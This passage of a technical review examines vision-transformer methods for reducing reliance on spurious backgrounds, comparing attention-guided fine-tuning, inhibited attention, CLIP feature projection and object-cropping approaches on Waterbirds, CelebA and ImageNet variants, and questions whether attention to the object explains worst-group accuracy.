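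Fine-tuning of this kind doesn't stop the network from using the background, because the network still receives every pixel and the loss acts only on an estimate of relevance. Chefer and colleagues found that without the third loss, the maps came to resemble the masks but accuracy fell sharply. A map that fits the object therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is good, and accuracy on new test sets is better evidence for their method.

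### Concept masks instead of whole objects

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, argue that an outline of the whole object is too coarse, since some parts of a bird are more useful than others for identifying its class. They use a language model to list visible concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings", and a segmentation model to find them in the training images. They keep concepts that appear in more than 15% of a class's images and check how well the segments cover the object. These steps left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes.

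The mask $S$ for an image is the union of its concept regions. With $\Phi_p$ as the relevance at position $p$, between 0 and 1, the two main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{concept} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{non\text{-}concept} = -\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p),$$

where $\bar S$ is everything outside the concept regions. The number of training images and the third loss are the same as in the earlier method. Nobody has to draw outlines, but the method relies on a language model and a segmentation model that already know the classes.

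The concepts may also include context. Elisha and colleagues say that water can help identify a duck, and a branch can help identify a lorikeet. If such concepts enter the mask, training rewards the model for using the same background that misleads classifiers on Waterbirds.

The table shows the accuracy of a ViT-B when each loss is removed in turn, to test which losses matter. The last column shows accuracy on SI-Score, a synthetic test set in which objects appear at different positions in the image.

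| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | SI-Score, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| All three losses | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 38.6% |
| No penalty outside the concepts | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% | 34.9% |
| No reward inside the concepts | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% | 38.6% |
| No classification loss | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% | 37.3% |

Without the penalty on relevance outside the concepts, the model loses 5.0 of the 8.0 points it had gained on ImageNet-A. Without the reward for relevance on the concepts, it keeps almost all of that gain. Suppressing the background seems to matter more than highlighting concepts such as beaks and wings. On ObjectNet, however, removing the penalty reduces the 7.2-point gain by only 0.6 points. Either the other loss terms can make up for the missing penalty, or the gain on ObjectNet has little to do with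 the background.

The evidence that concept masks beat plain outlines of whole objects is weaker. In a direct comparison on ImageNet-A, the ViT-B reached 26.1% accuracy with concepts and 24.1% with whole objects. But the paper gives three different figures for the ViT-B with concepts on this test set (27.8%, 26.1% and 24.1%), and the lowest equals the whole-object result. On ordinary ImageNet images the difference is slightly larger, with 82.6% for concepts and 80.3% for whole objects.

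The improvement carried over to classes that weren't in the fine-tuning set. Averaged over four models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the classes used in fine-tuning and by 8.0 points for the others. The models therefore learned more than where to look for particular animals. These test sets don't pair each class with matching and conflicting backgrounds, so they can't show how much worst-group accuracy would change.

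### Changing how attention weights are computed

To reduce the weight that the softmax leaves on irrelevant patches, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, subtract a second set of weights that is largest where the score is lowest. For scores $s_j$ in one row of the attention matrix,

$$A^+_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad A^-_j = \frac{e^{-s_j}}{\sum_k e^{-s_k}}, \qquad \tilde A_j = \max\big(A^+_j - \alpha A^-_j,\; 10^{-10}\big).$$

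The method then rescales the row so that it adds up to 1. The network learns the inhibition strength $\alpha$, which starts at 1. If a cow, a rein and the sky have scores of 2, 1 and 0, inhibition with $\alpha = 1$ raises the cow's weight from 0.67 to nearly 1.

The subtraction never reverses the order of the weights, since a higher score always means a larger $A^+$ and a smaller $A^-$. If the network gave the rein the highest score, inhibition would concentrate attention on the rein. The method can nearly exclude low-scoring patches, but it has no information about which ones show the object. It can help only if the network learns to score the object higher.

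The change requires no outlines, prompts or group labels, but van der Wal and colleagues trained the models with it from scratch. They measured how much of the relevance map lay on the object in ViT-S models trained on ImageNet-1k with and without inhibition. In the strongest parts of the map, this share was more than 25 percentage points higher with inhibition. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (79.0% against 78.9%).

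They also fitted linear probes on Waterbirds and averaged the results over three runs:

| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 94.2% | 87.0% | 81.6% | 89.6% |
| ViT-S with inhibition | 94.6% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 89.2% |
| DeiT-S | 95.9% | 88.6% | 81.5% | 91.8% |
| DeiT-S with inhibition | 96.0% | 88.0% | 83.5% | 90.9% |

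Worst-group accuracy rose by 2.2 points for the ViT-S, or about 14 of 642 birds. For waterbirds, the drop in accuracy from water to land backgrounds shrank from 8.0 to 5.4 points, so the model probably depends a little less on the background. With DeiT-S, the drop shrank by a similar amount for waterbirds but grew slightly for landbirds. Both effects are small compared with the change in the maps.

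Results were similar for object detection. Van der Wal and colleagues pasted objects from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, onto volcanoes, glaciers and other unlikely scenes. The score of an ordinary detector fell from 38.2 to 37.5, while the version with inhibition stayed at 38.6. Because the ordinary detector lost only 0.7 points, this test leaves little room for improvement.

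Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, instead train the attention between patches. Their extra loss measures the distance between a patch's attention weights and a target that spreads the weight equally over all patches of the same object class. They add it in three layers, near the beginning, middle and end of the network. The method needs object outlines only for the training images. It raised a ViT-B's mean average precision at naming all the objects in COCO photographs from 86.6 to 89.0. Trivedy and colleagues also report better results on pictures whose backgrounds an image generator had repainted.

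In principle, such a loss addresses the mixing of object and background in earlier layers. But it only discourages mixing, while iFAM's mask blocks it, and nine of the ViT-B's layers don't have the loss. The published formula also doesn't match the stated target. It applies a softmax to ones for the object and zeros for everything else, which gives patches outside the object positive weight. With 40 object patches out of 196, 59% of the target's weight would fall outside the object, unless the code excludes those patches in another way.

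### Removing the background from the feature vector

The last place to intervene is the finished feature vector. In CLIP, a text can replace the group labels that DFR needs and the search for attention heads that carry the background. Several methods turn a description of the spurious cue, such as "water background", into a direction $s$ of length 1 and subtract the part of the image vector $z$ that lies along it:

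$$z' = z - (z \cdot s)\,s.$$

ROBOSHOT, a baseline in *Think Twice*, uses a language model to list likely spurious cues, so the developer doesn't have to know them. TIE* shifts the image vector against the cue's direction instead of projecting the vector.

A projection removes all information along $s$, so the classifier can't use it. This works well only if the text describes only the background. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for the bird and the second for the background, and a waterbird on land has the vector (0.5, −1). If the text for "water" also suggests waterbirds, its direction might be (0.6, 0.8). The projection then gives (0.8, −0.6), which weakens the background without removing it and also changes the information about the bird.

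*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) learns a set of concepts as directions in the image vectors, uses text descriptions to identify those that represent the background, and rebuilds each vector from the remaining concepts. On Waterbirds, this raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy by 22.6 points.

In Wu and Cai's comparison, correcting the class texts with Orth-Cali worked almost as well on Waterbirds as changing the pixels with SegDebias. Orth-Cali, which removes the background direction from the text vectors, reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 71.6% for SegDebias. The difference was larger on CelebA, where Orth-Cali reached 76.1% and SegDebias 81.6%. Orth-Cali needs a description of the spurious cue, while SegDebias needs the name of the object and two additional models.

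Zaazou and Thomas retrain the encoder instead of subtracting a fixed direction. They obtained similar gains with a convolutional version of CLIP and with a ViT, so their approach doesn't depend on attention.

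## Whether attention to the object explains worst-group accuracy

Many of the methods described so far assume that a model does better on the worst group if it attends to the object. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The label depends on the object and not on the background.
2. The misleading cue lies outside the object.
3. The model's attention finds the object.
4. The model's prediction uses what the model attends to and nothing else.

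If all four premises were true, worst-group accuracy should rise with attention to the object. Waterbirds satisfies the first two almost by construction, because its labels come from the bird's species and its backgrounds come from unrelated photographs. Other datasets don't, and the last two premises can fail even on Waterbirds.

### Background as legitimate evidence

Whether a label depends only on the object is partly a question of what "spurious" means. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers use the word in several senses. In one sense, any cue outside the object is spurious, so only the pixels of a tench (a fish) are proper evidence for the label "tench". In another, a cue is spurious if it stops predicting the label in new settings. If a fungus grows only on birch wood, the wood is spurious in the first sense but not in the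 second, because the fungus will still be on birch in new photographs.

Context matters most when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a car that CLIP labels "plug" in a tight crop and "car" in the full picture. It also shows the opposite, an apple that CLIP recognizes in the crop but calls a tennis ball in the full picture. People use context too. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) varied one property of the context at a time, such as its amount or resolution, and measured how well people recognized the object. How much the context helped depended on the image.

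A model may also need context to find the object. A brown patch could be a bird or a stone, and the branch beneath it may show which it is. Photographs often contain several objects, and the label doesn't always name the most prominent one. Even methods that hide the background from the classifier, such as A² and iFAM, let the selector process the whole image.

*Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016) compared networks with people on 127 ImageNet classes. People recognized the objects better, but the networks were much better at identifying the class from the background alone. Combining networks trained on different parts of the image improved recognition.

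*ImageNet-Hard* tested how often six networks could classify ImageNet photographs from the background alone, with black boxes covering the objects. With one standard crop, the best network, a CLIP ViT-L, was right on 13.8% of images, and a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches was right on 13.4%. The experiment then gave each network many zoomed crops of each masked image and counted the image as solved if at least one crop led to the right label. By this count, the ViT-B solved 45.2% of images, the highest share of the six networks, and the average was 35.8%.

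The 45% figure is an upper limit, because choosing the best crop requires knowing the answer. The ViT-B classified 168 crops per image, and with that many tries, random guessing among 1,000 classes would hit the right label at least once for about 15% of images. The figure shows that many backgrounds contain some evidence about the label, but a classifier in ordinary use gets far less from them.

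The same experiment also masked the background and left the object visible. With the best zoom, the ViT-B solved 95.5% of these images, compared with 98.75% of the unmasked ones. *ImageNet-Hard* concludes that only 3.25% of images required the background. The share could be higher, because masking may have made some other images solvable and offset part of the loss. With one standard crop, masking the background lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 71.8%, though the black fill may have caused some of that drop.

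Training a model to ignore backgrounds can make it worse at using them when they help. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (2023) tested 170 models on each of two datasets. Models that coped better with irrelevant backgrounds tended to be worse at recognizing ambiguous objects when the background was helpful. GroupDRO and similar methods made models better at coping with irrelevant backgrounds but significantly worse at using helpful ones on one dataset, and four of five such methods also made them worse at this on the other.

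### When context stops helping

A simple calculation shows why context can help in one place and do harm in another. Let $o$ be the evidence from a bird's shape and $b$ the evidence from its background. If the two are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a waterbird ($W$) against a landbird ($L$) as

$$\frac{P(W \mid o, b)}{P(L \mid o, b)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(L)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid W)}{P(o \mid L)} \cdot \frac{P(b \mid W)}{P(b \mid L)}.$$

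Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of each stand on the matching background. A water background then favours "waterbird" by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. In a blurred photograph, the bird's shape might suggest the right type 80% of the time, so it favours the type it suggests by 4 to 1. When shape and background disagree, the background is the stronger evidence, so the most accurate classifier always follows it. This classifier is right on 95% of blurred birds, compared with 80% for shape alone.

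In a sharp photograph, the bird's shape might indicate the correct class 99% of the time. Those odds of 99 to 1 outweigh the background's 19 to 1, so the best classifier relies on shape and is right on 99% of birds in sharp photographs, whatever the background.

Now suppose the classifier moves to a region where half the birds of each type stand on water. If it keeps the old ratios, its accuracy on blurred birds falls to 50%, while shape alone would still give 80%. Using the background improves accuracy on blurred birds only when more than 80% of them match it. Accuracy on sharp birds doesn't change, because the classifier already identified them by shape. Real networks, however, can be misled by the background even when the object is in plain view. In the ImageNet-9 tests, a badly chosen background could make a network misclassify most objects.

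Worst-group accuracy penalizes the use of context even when context still predicts the label. With 95% of birds on matching backgrounds, the classifier that follows the background misclassifies every blurred bird in the two mismatched groups, so its worst-group accuracy on blurred birds is 0%, compared with 80% for a classifier that uses shape alone. However, it makes far fewer errors in total. The premise that only the object should count is therefore partly a choice about which errors matter.

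### Classifying the object and the full image separately

Instead of removing the background, Janouskova and colleagues classify the object and the full image separately and then choose between the two answers. Their method, RCOR, works as follows:

1. A detector finds boxes that may contain an object, without knowing the classes. It gives each box $k$ an "objectness" score $w_k$. RCOR keeps the box with the highest score, $w_1$, and all others that score above 0.2.
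2. A classifier labels the crop inside each box with confidence $p_k$, and RCOR picks the crop with the largest product $w_k p_k$.
3. A classifier labels the full image with confidence $p_F$.
4. RCOR returns the crop's label if $w_k p_k > w_1 p_F$, and the full image's label otherwise.

For example, two boxes might have objectness scores of 0.6 and 0.3 and confidences of 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.30 and 0.27, so RCOR picks the first box. If the confidence on the full image is 0.7, its product is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so RCOR uses the full-image prediction instead. When the chosen box also has the highest objectness, as here, both products contain the same objectness score, so RCOR uses the more confident prediction.

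The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and accuracy for the other datasets. Hard ImageNet contains 15 ImageNet classes with strong links between object and background, and FungiTastic contains photographs of fungi.

| Test set | Classifier | Full image | Object crop | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
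| Hard ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, common settings | ConvNeXt | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon settings | ConvNeXt | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| FungiTastic | ConvNeXt | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Spawrious | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 92.1% | 91.4% |

Cropping helps on Waterbirds and Spawrious, where the background is misleading, and hurts on FungiTastic, where it tends to be informative. In most rows, RCOR scores close to the better of the two inputs or slightly above it. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come simply from combining two predictions.

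Janouskova and colleagues trace the large loss on Hard ImageNet mainly to the detector, which often picks the wrong region, so the loss isn't good evidence that these objects need context. When they gave the detector the name of the correct class, RCOR with a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on crops reached 85.5%, compared with 79.2% without the name and 81.3% for the full image.

On CounterAnimal, cropping raises accuracy by 1.9 points in common settings and 6.0 in uncommon ones. A gain in common settings can't come from removing a misleading background, so some of the benefit probably comes from enlarging the animal. The difference between the two gains, about 4 points, is a better estimate of the background's effect than the full 6.0.

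RCOR is weak where confidence is a poor guide to correctness. On Spawrious, a classifier trained on bulldogs in jungles can confidently misclassify another breed in a jungle, so its confidence can't be used to detect that the link between breed and background has changed. Adding the full image therefore lowers accuracy by 4.5 points with a ResNet-50. With a ConvNeXt the drop is 11.4 points, because the full-image classifier is right only 37.9% of the time.

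Janouskova and colleagues also tested a method closer to the Bayesian rule on FungiTastic, which includes written records of each fungus's habitat. They reweighted the classifier's predictions by how often each species occurs in the recorded habitat. This raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3% for full images and from 44.0% to 48.2% for crops. The slightly larger gain for crops makes sense, because a full image already shows some of the habitat, and the rule would count that evidence twice. The same weights would cause errors in a region where the species grow in other habitats.

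### Hair colour in CelebA

In CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the cue is gender, the second premise fails. Even a crop that shows only hair may reveal its length and style, which often differ between men and women.

Rammohan and colleagues showed that A² fails on CelebA, where its attention maps concentrate on the face or lower body instead of the hair. With a DINOv2 ViT-S, worst-group accuracy fell from 31.1% on full images to 23.3% on the attended crops, or from 56 to 42 correct classifications among the 180 blond men in the test set. Average accuracy fell from 94.2% to 78.4%, so the crops evidently left out much of the evidence about hair colour.

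They then trained an adapter, a small network with about 3,000 parameters that corrects the attention map. It learns as follows:

1. The adapter receives the ViT's patch features and produces a correction, which is added to the original attention map.
2. The corrected map gives weights to 58 possible crops, nine of them 64 pixels wide and 49 of them 32 pixels wide. A differentiable selection step picks crops by these weights, so that small changes in the map have a measurable effect on the later loss.
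3. The frozen ViT embeds the crops, and a logistic regression learns to predict hair colour from them in a few gradient steps.
4. The logistic regression classifies training images held out from the previous step.
5. The error on these images passes back through the fitting and selection steps and changes the adapter's weights.

The adapter learns to choose crops from which a simple classifier can predict the label on new images. Its maps shifted to the hair, and worst-group accuracy rose to 66.1%.

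| Group | Test images | Full image | Default crops | Crops with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 9,767 | 95.1% | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Men, not blond | 7,535 | 99.4% | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 78.8% | 81.3% | 94.1% |
| Blond men | 180 | 31.1% | 23.3% | 66.1% |

Compared with using full images, the adapter improves accuracy on both blond groups and lowers it on both non-blond groups, so some of the gain in worst-group accuracy must come from answering "blond" more often. The accuracy gap between blond women and blond men shrinks from 47.7 to 28.0 points, which suggests less reliance on gender, but the gap between non-blond women and non-blond men grows from 4.3 to 9.1 points. Average accuracy falls by about 3 points. Worst-group accuracy is still well below the 87.8% that the best method reached on CelebA in Bell and colleagues' comparison.

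The held-out images come from the training set and have the same link between gender and hair colour as the rest. The adapter probably finds the hair because hair colour predicts the label better than gender does. If every training bird appeared on its matching background, the same procedure could learn to crop to the background instead of the bird.

Some misleading cues have no particular location, such as the overall brightness of an X-ray from one hospital. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, studied methods that use masks during training to move a network's relevance maps onto the region an expert considers important. The methods improved accuracy on test data that differed from the training data, but the improvement didn't correspond closely to how well the maps had moved onto that region. Viviano and colleagues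 suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always lie in one part of the image.

### Attention and accuracy across model sizes

On Waterbirds, the bird determines the label and the background cue lies outside the bird, so the dataset is a good test of whether attention to the object explains accuracy. The table combines four results that Rammohan and colleagues report for DINOv2. The last column gives the accuracy of a ViT-G that classifies one 64-pixel crop chosen by the model in that row.

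| Model | Attention mass in the box | Worst group, full image | Worst group, full image with DFR | Worst group, ViT-G on this model's crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.820 | 72.7% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| ViT-B | 0.764 | 84.0% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| ViT-L | 0.650 | 89.3% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| ViT-G | 0.608 | 92.8% | 96.4% | 89.9% |

On full images, the four models' worst-group accuracy falls as their attention on the bird rises. ViT-S has the most attention on the bird and the lowest accuracy, 20.1 points below ViT-G.

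This doesn't prove that attention to the bird is useless. More attention to the bird might help every model, but larger models also have better features, which might outweigh that effect. The DFR column avoids this problem because DFR changes only the final classifier. The ViT-S's attention to the bird is 0.820 in both full-image columns, yet its worst-group accuracy rises from 72.7% to 90.4% with DFR. Attention to the bird therefore can't explain the 17.7-point gain.

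Accuracy on full images also tends to rise with model size on the MetaShift tasks. From ViT-S to ViT-G, worst-group accuracy on Cat vs. Dog is 56.0%, 68.2%, 79.2% and 76.8%, and worst-class accuracy on Animals is 63.2%, 70.3%, 75.9% and 75.9%. Rammohan and colleagues measured attention mass only on Waterbirds and ImageNet. It falls with model size on both, so the pattern of accuracy rising while attention mass falls is probably not specific to Waterbirds.

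A model can also classify an image correctly without attending to the object. Van der Wal and colleagues show an image of a cat that an ordinary ViT labels correctly, although the relevance map highlights areas outside the cat. They interpret this as reliance on spurious background features. They may be right, but background patches can also carry information about the object, so the map alone is not enough to confirm their interpretation.

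Good localization doesn't make attention maps generally useful, either. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines training a student network to copy a teacher's attention. This worked with some teachers and not others, and how well the teachers' maps localized objects didn't distinguish the two groups.

Some evidence supports the argument. *FVG-PT* (2026) compares CLIP with two versions adapted to a particular task, one of which was also trained to focus on the foreground. On two datasets, the models whose GradCAM maps focused more on the object were also more accurate. But the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in how they were trained, and it uses average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. GradCAM maps also depend on the classifier's output, so a better classifier could have caused the better maps.

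### Why cropping changes the relationship

Crops chosen by models with more attention on the bird generally lead to higher worst-group accuracy, as the last column of the DINOv2 table shows. DINOv3 selectors give a similar result. With the same ViT-G as the embedder, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 94.5% when the smallest DINOv3 model chooses the crops and 90.3% when the largest does. The smallest model has an attention mass of 0.767 on the bird, compared with 0.577 for the largest.

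To see how this fits with the opposite trend on full images, suppose the final CLS vector is a weighted average of one vector for the object and one for the background:

$$z = m\,u_{\text{obj}} + (1-m)\,u_{\text{bg}}.$$

Here $m$ is the attention mass on the object. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then gives the score

$$s = m\,(w \cdot u_{\text{obj}}) + (1-m)\,(w \cdot u_{\text{bg}}).$$

Real networks also mix information between patches in earlier layers, but the simplified version is enough to show the point. The table uses made-up values for an image of a waterbird on land, and a positive score means a correct prediction.

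| Classifier | $m$ | $w \cdot u_{\text{obj}}$ | $w \cdot u_{\text{bg}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.82 | 1 | −6 | −0.26 |
| Small model with a refitted classifier | 0.82 | 1 | −1 | 0.64 |
| Large model | 0.61 | 3 | −2 | 1.05 |
| Large model on a crop of the bird | 1 | 3 | none | 3.00 |

The small model misclassifies the bird, even though it attends to the bird more than the large model does, because its classifier gives the background too much weight. Refitting the classifier corrects the error without changing the attention. The large model classifies the bird correctly because it has stronger evidence about the bird and its classifier relies less on the background.

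A perfect crop removes the background term, but if the crop misses the bird, the classifier can't recover it. In A², the selector's attention matters because it determines what the classifier receives, whereas in the unmodified model the same attention map is just one of many intermediate steps.

The crop results therefore don't imply that ViT-G would do better on full images if its own attention were more concentrated on the bird. The results for ViT-L and ViT-G also show that attention mass doesn't fully predict crop quality. This may be because the crop depends on where the densest 64-pixel square lies, which can differ between two maps with the same total mass in the box.

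### When better localization raises worst-group accuracy

Selecting more of the object and less of the misleading cue does tend to give higher worst-group accuracy under narrower conditions, when the classifier receives only the selected region and the embedder and training method stay the same. The rest of the image has to be removed before the embedder processes it, because masking it later leaves background information in the object's features.

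The claim also requires that the cue be spatially separable from the object and that the object be recognizable without its surroundings. Rammohan and colleagues similarly limit A² to cases where the label describes the dominant foreground object and the distractors are elsewhere in the image. CelebA does not meet these conditions, and images of blurred birds or of fungi with a distinctive habitat may not meet them either.

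The selector must also work on the rare group, and an average over all images can hide a failure there. If a selector missed the bird in a fifth of the test images of waterbirds on land, this would affect only about 2% of the whole test set and barely change the average attention mass, but it could lower worst-group accuracy by up to 20 points.

Finally, cropping can help only if the background is causing errors. Otherwise it corrects little and may remove useful context, which probably explains why it lowered ViT-G's accuracy on MetaShift Animals.
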